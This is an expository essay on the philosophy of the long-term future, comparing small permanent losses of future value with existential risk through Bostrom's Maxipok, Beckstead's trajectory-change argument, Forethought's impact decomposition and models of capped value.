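# Irreversible Loss of a Small Fraction of the Achievable Future

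## What the achievable future is and what it means to lose part of it

Human civilisation is a few thousand years old and could last for hundreds of millions of years more. Philosophers who study the long-term future have mostly asked how to keep it from ending early. But people might also survive, and perhaps live very well, yet permanently lose a small share of what they could have had, for example because of a flawed constitution that nobody can repeal or a region of space that nobody can reach any longer. Some philosophers hold that permanently losing even one percent of what the future could be worth is a grave loss, comparable to a one percent chance of extinction. Others reply that survival matters far more, or that small losses rarely last, so long-term planning should aim only to avoid catastrophe. They disagree partly about ethics and partly about facts, but also because it is unclear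 what "one percent" means.

### How long and how large the future could be

The Sun sets the limit on how long life on Earth can last, because it brightens steadily as it ages. As the climate warms, rain breaks down silicate rock faster, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air and partly offsets the warming by weakening the greenhouse effect. But plants need carbon dioxide, so in the far future they will die from either a lack of it or the heat.

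Estimates of how long plant life will last have grown over the decades. Lovelock and Whitfield estimated another 100 million years in 1982, and Caldeira and Kasting estimated 900 million in 1992. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simple ones behind most such estimates. They found that plants could last up to about 1.8 billion years, roughly when Earth would lose its oceans. If rock weathering responds strongly to temperature, plants would last that long only if some could survive on one part per million of carbon dioxide; with the conventional limit of ten parts, they would starve in 1.35 billion years. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), Zhu, Graham and Abbot examined whether weathering on the ocean floor or irregular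 volcanic activity could make plants die out much sooner, and concluded that land plants still probably have more than a billion years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if Earth can sustain a billion people at a time for a billion years, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. That is more than a million future lives for each person alive today.

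Settling other star systems would raise the total enormously. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom (2003) supposed in *Astronomical Waste* that ten billion people could live around an average star. For the whole accessible universe, his later paper gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience if future minds run on computers. These numbers describe what the available matter and energy could support, not how likely anyone is to use them that way.

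Physics also limits the total. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today can only reach places that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that this region contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can currently observe. In about 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will have lost all contact. These limits hold only if the standard cosmological model is right about the acceleration. If it is, the reachable universe is finite, and it makes sense to speak of losing a percentage of it.

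How much it matters to lose part of the achievable future depends on whose lives count. An impersonal view counts the wellbeing of everyone who might ever live, whether or not their existence depends on our choices. A person-affecting view gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so it leaves out most of the vast number of possible future people.

### From resources to value

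Resources such as stars and energy are valuable only because of what people or their successors do with them. Bostrom's 2003 essay describes suns that shine on "empty rooms" while usable energy drains away. He was troubled by the absence of the lives that this energy could have sustained.

A civilisation can lose almost all of the future's value while losing almost none of its resources. Bostrom describes a bad future in which machines replace biological minds, grow rich and capable, and have no conscious experience. Such a civilisation could use every star within reach and still, arguably, contain nobody who benefits. Conversely, a civilisation that fails to reach one percent of the available galaxies loses one percent of the achievable value only if value grows in proportion to resources. If a flourishing society on a few thousand worlds is already nearly as good as things can get, losing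 those galaxies removes almost no value.

On the proportional assumption, a civilisation that uses all its resources one percent less efficiently forever loses exactly as much as one that never reaches one percent of the galaxies it could reach. Bostrom noted that such persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future, and that a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting to make the long run slightly more efficient.

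Measuring shares of value requires a scale with a bottom and a top. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, so total extinction scores zero. The top is the achievable value, which is the value of the best future that people and their successors could realistically bring about. Forethought defines this as the future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution, so one gives only a one in ten thousand chance to anything better.

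The word "realistically" is needed because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves found in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a measure based on the best future that remains possible at all would hardly ever fall. Even after extinction, she points out, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom.

### Setbacks, partial losses and catastrophes

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the future as a curve over time, whose height at each moment is how well things are going. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. The curve dips and then rejoins its old path after a setback, but never rejoins it after a permanent loss.

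A small but permanent drop in value can easily add up to a greater loss than a total but temporary one. Suppose a future would run at a steady level for a billion years. A disaster that removes all value for a thousand years, followed by full recovery, loses a thousand years' worth. A permanent drop of one percent loses ten million years' worth, ten thousand times as much, although people living through it might never notice that anything was wrong.

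Derek Parfit made a related point about war in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population and with one that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much greater one between the two wars, because the survivors of a 99 percent war could rebuild and the history of civilisation could continue. (If they never rebuilt, the war would belong with the permanent losses after all.)

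The most serious permanent losses are existential catastrophes. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Either outcome is an existential catastrophe, but people can survive the second, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

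"Drastic" is vague, and Bostrom comes closest to defining it when he describes a "dismally" flawed future as one that allows only a small part of the value people could otherwise have realised. Greaves says an existential catastrophe removes "a large fraction" of the future's expected value, and comments that 90 percent would be a sensible threshold but 50 percent would also be reasonable. Forethought is much stricter and reserves the idea for outcomes within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. An event that destroys 60 percent of the future's value could therefore count as an existential catastrophe for one writer and not for another, but none of them sets the threshold anywhere near a one percent loss.

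A partial loss is a permanent loss too small to count as an existential catastrophe. It is one kind of trajectory change, a lasting change, for better or worse, in how well the future goes. Some writers also count preventing extinction as a trajectory change. The essay *past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, leaving out preventing or causing an existential catastrophe. It also requires that the effects last extremely long, would not have happened anyway, and matter morally.

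Lock-in is the usual explanation for how a partial loss could last. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the term to mean that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, such as a division of star systems among rival groups. Lock-in can preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones, so it is a loss only when what it preserves is worse than what people would otherwise have achieved.

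A loss can count as permanent without being certain to last. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling, and argues that the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite that chance. The same reasoning applies to small losses, where what matters in advance is how likely they are to last.

### Trading a share of the future against risk

Most of this literature combines probabilities with values by using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £10.

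Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, calls these two factors Surviving and Flourishing. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value of the future as a whole is P × K.

Now suppose that something permanently removes a share f of the surviving future. K falls to (1 − f) × K, and the cost is f × P × K. Suppose instead that the risk of catastrophe rises by d. P falls to P − d, and the cost is d × K. The two costs are equal when

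d = f × P.

With P = 0.8, a permanent one percent loss is therefore as bad as a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, from 20 percent to 20.8 percent. The equivalent rise is less than a full point because the partial loss makes no difference in the 20 percent of cases where a catastrophe happens anyway. It approaches one percentage point as survival becomes more certain.

The result does not depend on K. Someone who expects 10¹⁶ future lives and someone who expects 10⁵² will agree on the exchange rate if they agree on f and P. The number of future lives matters a great deal when comparing the far future with the present, but it does not affect whether partial loss or catastrophe is the greater concern, because it multiplies both sides equally.

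A single decision can affect P and K at once. Forethought splits the total effect of an action x, compared with doing nothing useful (b, for baseline), into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The term before the plus sign is the "existential impact", the gain or loss from a change in the chance of catastrophe. The other term is the "trajectory impact", the gain or loss from a change in how good the surviving future is. Forethought's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from engineered disease from 1 percent to zero, but would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent worse at all later times. If no other catastrophe threatens, the existential impact is a gain of 0.01 × K and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05 × K, so expected value falls from 0.99 × K to 0.95 × K. The government would still be the better choice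 under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

If the loss has only a probability q of lasting, and does almost no harm otherwise, the expected loss falls to q × f × P × K. With q at one in ten, the one percent loss equals 0.08 points of risk instead of 0.8. If a catastrophe would leave some value behind, each point of risk reduces expected value by less, so the same partial loss equals a somewhat larger rise in risk.

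### One percent of what?

So far, f has been a share of K, the value that people can expect if they survive. "One percent of the future" could equally mean one percent of the achievable value, and the two can differ widely.

If the achievable future has a value of 1 and the future given survival is worth, on average, only a tenth of that, then K = 0.1. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses this figure and a survival probability of 80 percent. One percent of the expected value given survival is then 0.001, and losing it is still as bad as adding 0.8 percentage points of catastrophe risk. One percent of the achievable value is 0.01, which is ten percent of the expected value given survival. Losing that much lowers K from 0.10 to 0.09 and is as bad as adding eight percentage points of risk, or ten if survival is otherwise certain. Raising K from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much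 good as removing the entire 20 percent risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.10.

Losing a share g of the achievable value is as bad as raising the risk by g × P / K. If K is close to 1, it hardly matters which percentage a writer means, but if K is 0.01, one percent of the achievable value is all that survivors could expect.

The definition of existential catastrophe is ambiguous in the same way. If loss is measured against the best achievable future, a future worth a tenth as much has lost nine tenths of its potential, and many people would call that drastic. But if all such futures counted as catastrophes, K could not be as low as 0.1, because K is an average over only the futures that avoid catastrophe. Forethought avoids this problem by confining catastrophe to futures worth almost nothing, and Greaves does so by measuring the loss against what one could previously expect.

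Whether an event removes one percent of the expected future or one percent of the achievable value depends on what the event does. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that K is 0.1 because a tenth of the reachable galaxies will go to people who use them as well as possible and the rest will be wasted. If an accident puts a random one percent of the galaxies out of reach, most of those would have been wasted anyway, and the loss is one percent of the expected future, or 0.8 points of risk. If a treaty instead transfers one percent of the galaxies from the people who would have used them well to the people who will waste them, the loss is one percent of the achievable value, or eight points.

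## The argument that small permanent losses rival existential risk

Bostrom wrote little about small permanent losses in his early papers, which is surprising if a permanent one percent loss is almost as bad as a full percentage point of catastrophe risk. He was mostly comparing existential risk with faster technological progress and ordinary charity. The case for taking small permanent losses seriously grew out of his argument about those comparisons and uses nearly all of the same premises.

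### From the size of the future to "Minimize existential risk!"

Bostrom's 2003 essay begins by arguing that if an advanced civilisation could fill the nearby galaxies with people whose lives are worth living, every year of delay prevents some of those people from ever existing. A utilitarian who wants to maximise wellbeing would therefore seem to do more good by bringing that civilisation about slightly sooner than by almost anything else.

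Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could speed up or slow down settlement by decades at most. Delay would therefore lose a tiny share of the achievable future, while a catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that, for standard utilitarians, the instruction to maximise expected wellbeing simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

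Bostrom says the argument assumes that future lives are worth living and that their value does not depend on when people live. It also assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are also happy. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if only some significant part of what is good adds up in this way. The conclusion is much weaker on a person-affecting view. On that view, he writes, if nobody alive today will live long enough to use the resources of other galaxies, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts about 40 years from each existing life, which makes it comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

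These assumptions apply to more than catastrophes, so anyone who accepts them has the same kind of reason to care about a permanent one percent fall in the wellbeing of all those future people. Bostrom's essay weighs the chance that people will settle the galaxies against how soon they do, and a lasting fall in wellbeing affects neither.

Bostrom had proposed a practical rule, Maxipok, a year earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). Under this rule, any outcome without an existential disaster counts as "okay". He offered it as a corrective to people's tendency to choose altruistic projects that make them feel good. Reducing existential risk gives them little of that feeling because such risks do not yet hurt anyone. He called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best" and a kind of satisficing rule, meaning one that aims for a good enough result. He distinguished it from maximin, which selects the action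 with the best worst-case outcome. Some existential risk will always remain, so extinction is the worst case whatever people do, and followers of maximin might as well enjoy themselves now instead of trying to reduce the risk.

Maxipok gives no weight to small losses because it is a satisficing rule. A future that achieves all of its potential and one that permanently falls five percent short both count as okay, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

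When Bostrom restated Maxipok in 2013, he supported it with a calculation. If the Earth has room for 10¹⁶ more lives, then reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Even much smaller reductions in risk would far outweigh saving lives today. But by the same multiplication, making each of those 10¹⁶ lives better by one part in a hundred million, without changing the risk, is also worth 10⁸ lives. Both changes matter far more than ordinary good works because the future is so large, but its size is no reason to rank one above the other.

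### Beckstead's six steps

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead laid out Bostrom's reasoning step by step and located the gap. In paraphrase, the "astronomical waste" argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity can be expected to have an astronomically large influence in the future.
2. If so, the future has an astronomically high expected value.
3. If so, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
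4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. If what matters most is maximising humanity's potential, and some actions reduce existential risk by such an amount, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions affect existential risk.

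Beckstead agreed that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and he thought work on specific existential risks was promising. But he objected to step 5, because the earlier steps establish that the long-term future is enormously important and that people can do something about existential risk. It does not follow that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve the long-term future.

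He separated three kinds of benefit to show a gap in Bostrom's argument. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are fairly quick and predictable. It may also speed up development very slightly, because the child grows up to contribute more to the economy. The third kind comes from actions that change the world's course in a lasting way. Thomas Edison's work on the light bulb mostly brought forward something that another inventor would have produced anyway, whereas the men who drafted the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and amending it has been hard ever since. Bostrom had given reasons for ranking existential risk above proximate benefits and faster development, but not above other lasting changes.

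Beckstead therefore rewrote the last three steps, replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory":

- 4′. Some of our actions can be expected to change our development trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
- 5′. If what matters most is maximising humanity's potential, and some actions change the trajectory by such an amount, then what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions change it.
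- 6′. Therefore, what it is best to do depends primarily on how our actions change our development trajectory.

Beckstead used "trajectory change" broadly, to include preventing an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts step 4 must therefore accept 4′, and even someone who is sure that only extinction is worth worrying about can accept the new conclusion. This makes the revised argument safer but, as he admitted, less focused.

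Beckstead thought the revision favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science, parenting or political institutions. People can list the main existential risks and study them one at a time, but the possible small trajectory changes are too numerous, and their effects too hard to foresee, for that method to work well. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus, for example. But an effect adds to the expected value of an action only if people have some idea whether it will be good or bad. If the long-run effects of better schooling are as likely to be harmful as helpful, their size is no reason to fund it. So Beckstead's case for broad efforts also has to assume that wiser and better educated people will, on average, leave a better world.

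### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent his essay to Bostrom before publishing it and printed Bostrom's emailed reply at the end. Bostrom began by warning that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, and will eventually arrive at something like "do what is best", which is indisputable but useless. He added that learning anything fruitful requires looking at the world as well as at concepts.

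Beckstead's version does not go that far, but it still implies that people should stop judging projects by their immediate benefits or by how much they hasten progress, which many would find hard to accept. Bostrom is right, though, that it gives less direction. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk can start from a list of dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but in 2013 nobody had a comparable list of small permanent losses.

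He also pointed out that existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes. If humanity became permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. This covers large losses, but a five percent loss is not radical. Widening the definition to cover every permanent loss would not help, because maxipok would then mean maximising the chance of losing nothing at all, and its followers would have to treat a five percent loss as equal to extinction.

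Bostrom's main point was empirical. In a passage that Forethought later quoted, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is useful to the extent that likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones. If plausible futures are instead spread evenly between very bad and very good, people will need a more complicated calculation. He thought the two-category picture had some merit because extinction is all or nothing, and because civilisations that start out good enough might gradually approach the best possible course. A small flaw at the start would then not be permanent.

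He conceded that a fuller analysis would include effects that the simple concept of existential risk leaves out, a point defenders of Maxipok usually don't mention. In some scenarios, the world's values or its ability to coordinate could vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome would vary with them. Beckstead's objection depends on this possibility.

Beckstead agreed that the disagreement was about whether civilisations that last long enough nearly always end up close to the best outcome. If they do, existential risk is the thing to work on. But he added that people would need to be highly confident that they do before relying on the size of the future alone to put existential risk first. This seems to be the right burden of proof, because Bostrom concluded that one kind of lasting change should dominate all the others, and the mere possibility that the others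 fade away is not enough to support that conclusion.

### Separating survival from quality

Beckstead had shown a gap in the argument but offered no way to measure what might fill it. MacAskill and Guive Assadi offered one in January 2026, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Their measure is the formula for existential and trajectory impact given earlier. Pₓ and Kₓ are the values of P and K if people do x, and P_b and K_b are their values at the baseline, where people waste the time or money they control.

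If a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero, the gain over the baseline is PₓKₓ − P_bK_b. Adding and subtracting PₓK_b splits this gain into the two parts:

PₓKₓ − P_bK_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

One could also make the split by multiplying the change in survival by Kₓ and the change in quality by P_b. The total would be the same, and for small changes the two methods give almost identical parts.

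An action can have a negative trajectory impact without making any future worse. K is the average value of the futures in which people avoid catastrophe, so it falls if an action rescues futures worth less than that average. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 1. A new safety measure rescues another 10 percent of possible futures, each worth 0.5. Expected value rises from 0.80 to 0.85, but K drops from 1 to 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.944. The formula gives an existential impact of +0.10 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, even though no future got worse. People choosing between actions should therefore go by the total impact, which here is +0.05.

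With these definitions, MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close-to-near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90 percent of the greatest possible impact and "close-to-near-best" 88 percent. If the claim is true, nobody can do nearly as much good as possible without also doing nearly as much as possible to prevent catastrophe. It is false if someone could do that much good mainly by improving the values or institutions of the surviving future.

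The precise claim would be true if Dichotomy and two other assumptions held, both of which MacAskill and Assadi regard as fairly innocuous. The first is that people can make a real difference to the chance of a near-worthless future. The second is that the differences in value among very good futures are tiny compared with the gap between good and worthless ones. Under these conditions, trajectory impact could never be large.

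### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi's main example is the strong world government described earlier, which removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 percent worse. The risk comes from small terrorist groups armed with advanced bioweapons, and part of the price of removing it is a loss of cultural and moral diversity. If there are no other risks, and an undiminished future is worth 1, the choice looks like this:

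| | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Strong world government | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Anyone following Maxipok would still form the government. The case also contradicts the precise claim, because staying with separate governments is the best option overall but achieves none of the available existential impact.

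A world government that removes a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth having only if it permanently reduces the value of the future by less than 1 percent. A small permanent loss can therefore outweigh a reduction in extinction risk if the reduction is also small.

The answer also depends on how long the danger and the damage last. The example's 1 percent risk applies to this century. If terrorists would pose the same risk in every later century, humanity's chance of surviving without a world government would be 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 percent, after five centuries and 94.1 percent after six. Six centuries are a negligible part of a future lasting millions of years, so a government that ended such a danger for good would be the better choice. It would also be the better choice if its authoritarian habits had only a one in ten chance of lasting, since the expected loss would then be half a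 percent. Strong World Government shows that the best action can leave more existential risk in place, but not how often real choices are like this.

### What people can do about each problem

Beckstead readily agreed that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But he said that "X is a bigger problem than Y" only weakly supports "people should work on X." What people should work on also depends on how much effort already goes into each problem, how easy progress is, and what additional money or work would achieve.

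He made the point to stop people from favouring work on extinction risk merely because extinction is the larger loss, but it applies equally to anyone who favours trajectory changes. Even if a permanent one percent loss is as bad as a one percent chance of extinction, preventing one may be a better use of a year's work than preventing the other. Suppose survival is nearly certain and a foundation can spend its budget either on lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or on lowering the chance of a permanent one percent loss by 5 percentage points. The first is worth 0.001 of the expected future and the second 0.0005. If the same money could lower the chance of the partial loss by 20 points, the second would be worth 0.002, twice as much as the first.

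In an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant writing as OscarD pointed out that many more people will want to prevent extinction than to improve the long-term trajectory. This suggests that extinction work has more allies and is easier to advance, while trajectory work is more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing. He noted that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay an enormous sum to avoid extinction. At that rate, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to each of them, or about $3.4 trillion altogether.

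People's willingness to pay is a poor guide to what governments will spend. Bostrom observes that safety from existential risk is a global public good, so a country that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Most of those who would benefit have not been born and cannot contribute. The problem should be worse for small permanent losses, because people alive today have their own lives to protect from extinction but may never notice that the future has become five percent less valuable. If someone can find a way to prevent such losses, additional work on them could therefore do more good than additional work on extinction. The general argument does not show whether anyone can, and Beckstead himself said that the answer probably depended on messy details about specific opportunities.

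### Maxipok as a heuristic

MacAskill and Assadi published a short version of their paper, *Against Maxipok* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. In a reply there, Owen Cotton-Barratt questioned what the paper had refuted, rather than its arithmetic (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that it is a mistake to ask whether Maxipok is true or false, because it is a heuristic and no heuristic gives the right answer every time. He thought it should be judged by how often it guides people well, compared with other heuristics they might reasonably have used.

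He said that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted something closer to "strong Maxipok", the view that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. Even when he generally accepted Maxipok, he was not sure he would have endorsed their precise version. They needed an equally strong form of Dichotomy to support that version, and he doubted that Bostrom had ever held one.

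Bostrom wrote in 2002 and again in 2013 that Maxipok was at best a rule of thumb. But in a 2003 essay he told standard utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and in the abstract he advised them to focus all their efforts on it. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that Bostrom sometimes wrote in support of the strong view and that other people had used Maxipok in that way. So MacAskill and Assadi were criticizing a position that some people had taken, even if many people who use the rule believe something milder.

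Cotton-Barratt suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy for the milder position, in which most lock-ins that would predictably move the future away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Such a lock-in would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent it. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

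Part of this disagreement is about words. If a lock-in leaves 8 percent of the value, Cotton-Barratt would count preventing it as work on existential risk. Forethought elsewhere uses a strict threshold that counts only futures worth almost nothing as catastrophes, and by that threshold the same work would be a trajectory change. Both sides would want people to do it. Their substantive disagreement is about lock-ins that lose 5 percent or 30 percent of the value, which MacAskill and Assadi think are a serious possibility and Cotton-Barratt thinks are unusual.

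A heuristic can fail in some cases and still be useful, so if Maxipok is a heuristic, a single case like Strong World Government cannot refute it. Cotton-Barratt wanted MacAskill and Assadi to provide practical guidelines for finding better actions, and to argue that people who followed them would do better on average. He thought they had made useful suggestions but had not made that argument. MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with a rule to avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that happen, as part of a wider effort on "grand challenges" that could change the future's expected value by at least a tenth of a percent. This rule covers cases that Maxipok misses, but it is harder to apply. Rival governments can agree that nobody should cause human extinction without agreeing on what a good future looks like, but they would find it much harder to agree on which lock-ins are harmful.

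Still, the defence is weaker for decisions like Strong World Government, in which people gain safety by concentrating power or closing off later choices. People can recognise this type of decision in advance, and where they can see that a rule of thumb is likely to mislead them, they have good reason to set it aside and do the longer calculation.

Another possible heuristic keeps most of Bostrom's view and adds a second goal. *Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the website LessWrong, accepts that the great futures are probably about equally good and much better than nearly all others.

 

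Reaching a great future takes many correct decisions, which people are very unlikely to make by luck. It therefore almost certainly requires a system of decision-making that reliably gets things right, which the essay calls good reflective governance. Such a system would tend to preserve and improve itself, so it would be stable, as extinction is. People can therefore aim for it even though they cannot foresee much else about the distant future.

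This second goal resembles one that Bostrom suggested to Beckstead in 2013, a civilisation capable of resolving moral uncertainty well, which people with different moral views could all work towards. It also gives a follower of Maxipok a reason to hesitate over the strong world government, which might end the threat from terrorists but leave its citizens less able to notice and correct their mistakes. *Beyond Maxipok* nevertheless advises against trying to set up any particular version of reflective governance yet, because nobody knows everything it needs. A thoughtful dictatorship that had missed something valuable could be just as hard to leave as a good system.

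## Whether one percent of a vast good is a serious loss

Moral theories differ on how much value disappears when the future loses one percent of its resources, population or wellbeing, and on whether people should care about such a loss as much as they care about problems today.

### The case from addition

For a total utilitarian, the value of the future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a small share of an enormous total is still enormous. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that even if people stay on Earth and last only about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10¹⁴ more lives. If everyone in that future is one percent worse off, the total loss equals the entire wellbeing of a trillion people, more than a hundred times as many as are alive today.

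Doubts about whether humanity will survive do little to change this. A 50 percent chance that nobody will live in the future only halves the expected number of lives. But Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would make the expected number a hundred times larger than it would be with ten billion people per century for a million years.

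They use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, as a benchmark for the good that money can do now. At that price, a billion dollars would save 250,000 people from malaria. If the same money lowered the chance of the trillion-life loss by one in a million, it would do as much expected good as saving a million people.

### Beckstead's argument from conservation

Many people doubt that creating extra happy people is good, however many there could be. In 2014 Beckstead tried to show that the long run matters enormously without assuming that creating them is good.

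He started from a case of Parfit's in which a community can conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice also affects who has children with whom, and when, so different people will eventually exist. Nobody born in the poorer centuries would have been better off if the community had conserved, because they would never have been born. Yet it seems obvious that the community should conserve.

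Beckstead added a "Principle of Scale": other things being equal, ensuring a higher quality of life for N people is N times as good as doing so for one. If a vast number of people will live in the future anyway, it follows that improving their lives is vastly important. He had no proof that the principle still holds for astronomical numbers, but he saw no good reason to drop it except dislike of its implications. The argument should also appeal to people who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

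The argument applies to only some of the losses that writers call "one percent of the future". It applies directly if a flawed constitution makes everyone's life worse, but it gives no reason to mind if some galaxies move out of reach and fewer people live as a result.

The principle also compares equal benefits to different numbers of people, so it does not show that a slight loss to each of many people can outweigh a severe loss to a few. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, mentions ways of adding up welfare that ignore comparatively trivial gains and losses. On such a view, making everyone one percent worse off might matter little compared with deaths today, even though depriving one percent of people of everything would be terrible.

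### If value has a ceiling

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, with almost no war, needless suffering or environmental damage. They admit that, intuitively, no future seems good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. The intuition suggests that value has a ceiling, and that a fairly modest civilisation could achieve a good part of that maximum.

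A simple formula for capped value is

V = 1 − exp(−R/s),

where R is the amount of resources that people use well and s sets how quickly extra resources stop mattering. The ceiling is 1. Losing one percent of R then has very different effects at different points on the curve:

| Resources | Share of the ceiling reached | Value lost with 1% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| s | 63% | 0.58% |
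| 3s | 95% | 0.16% |
| 10s | 99.995% | 0.0005% |

On a linear view, the loss would be 1 percent in every row. At 10s, people would have to lose about 54 percent of their resources to lose 1 percent of the value, and a 1 percent chance of extinction would be about 2,100 times as bad as a certain loss of 1 percent of resources. This strongly supports the view that planning should concentrate on survival. MacAskill and Assadi consider this argument as a possible defence of Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, but they reject it for several reasons.

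One objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is that it makes present choices depend on distant populations. If enough happy aliens exist, or enough people lived well in ancient Egypt, the universe may already be near the ceiling, so our descendants can add little. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that such facts affect what people ought to do today.

A believer in a ceiling could respond by counting only lives that people can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show how this goes wrong for average utilitarians, who judge a population by its average welfare. Suppose Ann acts first and Ben acts later, and each tries to raise the average among people who live from then on. Ann can create one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, or one with welfare −1, who will live afterwards. Ben can create three people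 with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Ann creates the person with welfare 0, Ben will ignore that life and create the one person with welfare 6, so the average from Ann's point of view will be 3. If Ann creates the person with welfare −1, Ben will create the three people, and the average will be 3.5. Ann therefore creates the unhappy person, although both would have preferred the person with welfare 0 followed by the three with welfare 5.

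If value has a ceiling, the value of extra happy people depends on distant lives. This is awkward, but it hardly refutes the idea of a ceiling, because anyone who accepts one already thinks that the value of extra happy people depends on how many others there are.

#### Does a large universe make capped value nearly linear?

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that a ceiling on value would make little practical difference in a large universe. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity can change only a tiny part of the universe's total value. People who believe in a ceiling should therefore act much as if value were linear.

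Whether this works depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that welfare elsewhere amounts to B, in the same units as R. With the formula above, humanity adds

exp(−B/s) × (1 − exp(−R/s)).

The background multiplies the value of everything humanity can achieve by the same factor, exp(−B/s), where s is the distance over which the curve bends. If R is 10s, losing one percent of the resources therefore removes only 0.0005 percent of humanity's contribution, however large B is. The hyperbolic tangent, MacAskill and Assadi's example of a capped function, behaves almost the same way when B is large. In both cases the loss is small because humanity's part of the curve is long compared with s, even though it is short compared with the whole universe.

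The reply does work for curves that flatten more slowly. If value is T/(T + s), where T is total welfare in the universe, and R is again 10s, losing 1 percent of R removes 0.09 percent of humanity's contribution when nobody else exists. When the background is a thousand times as large as R, the same loss removes almost exactly 1 percent. The reply also works if s is far larger than anything humanity could achieve.

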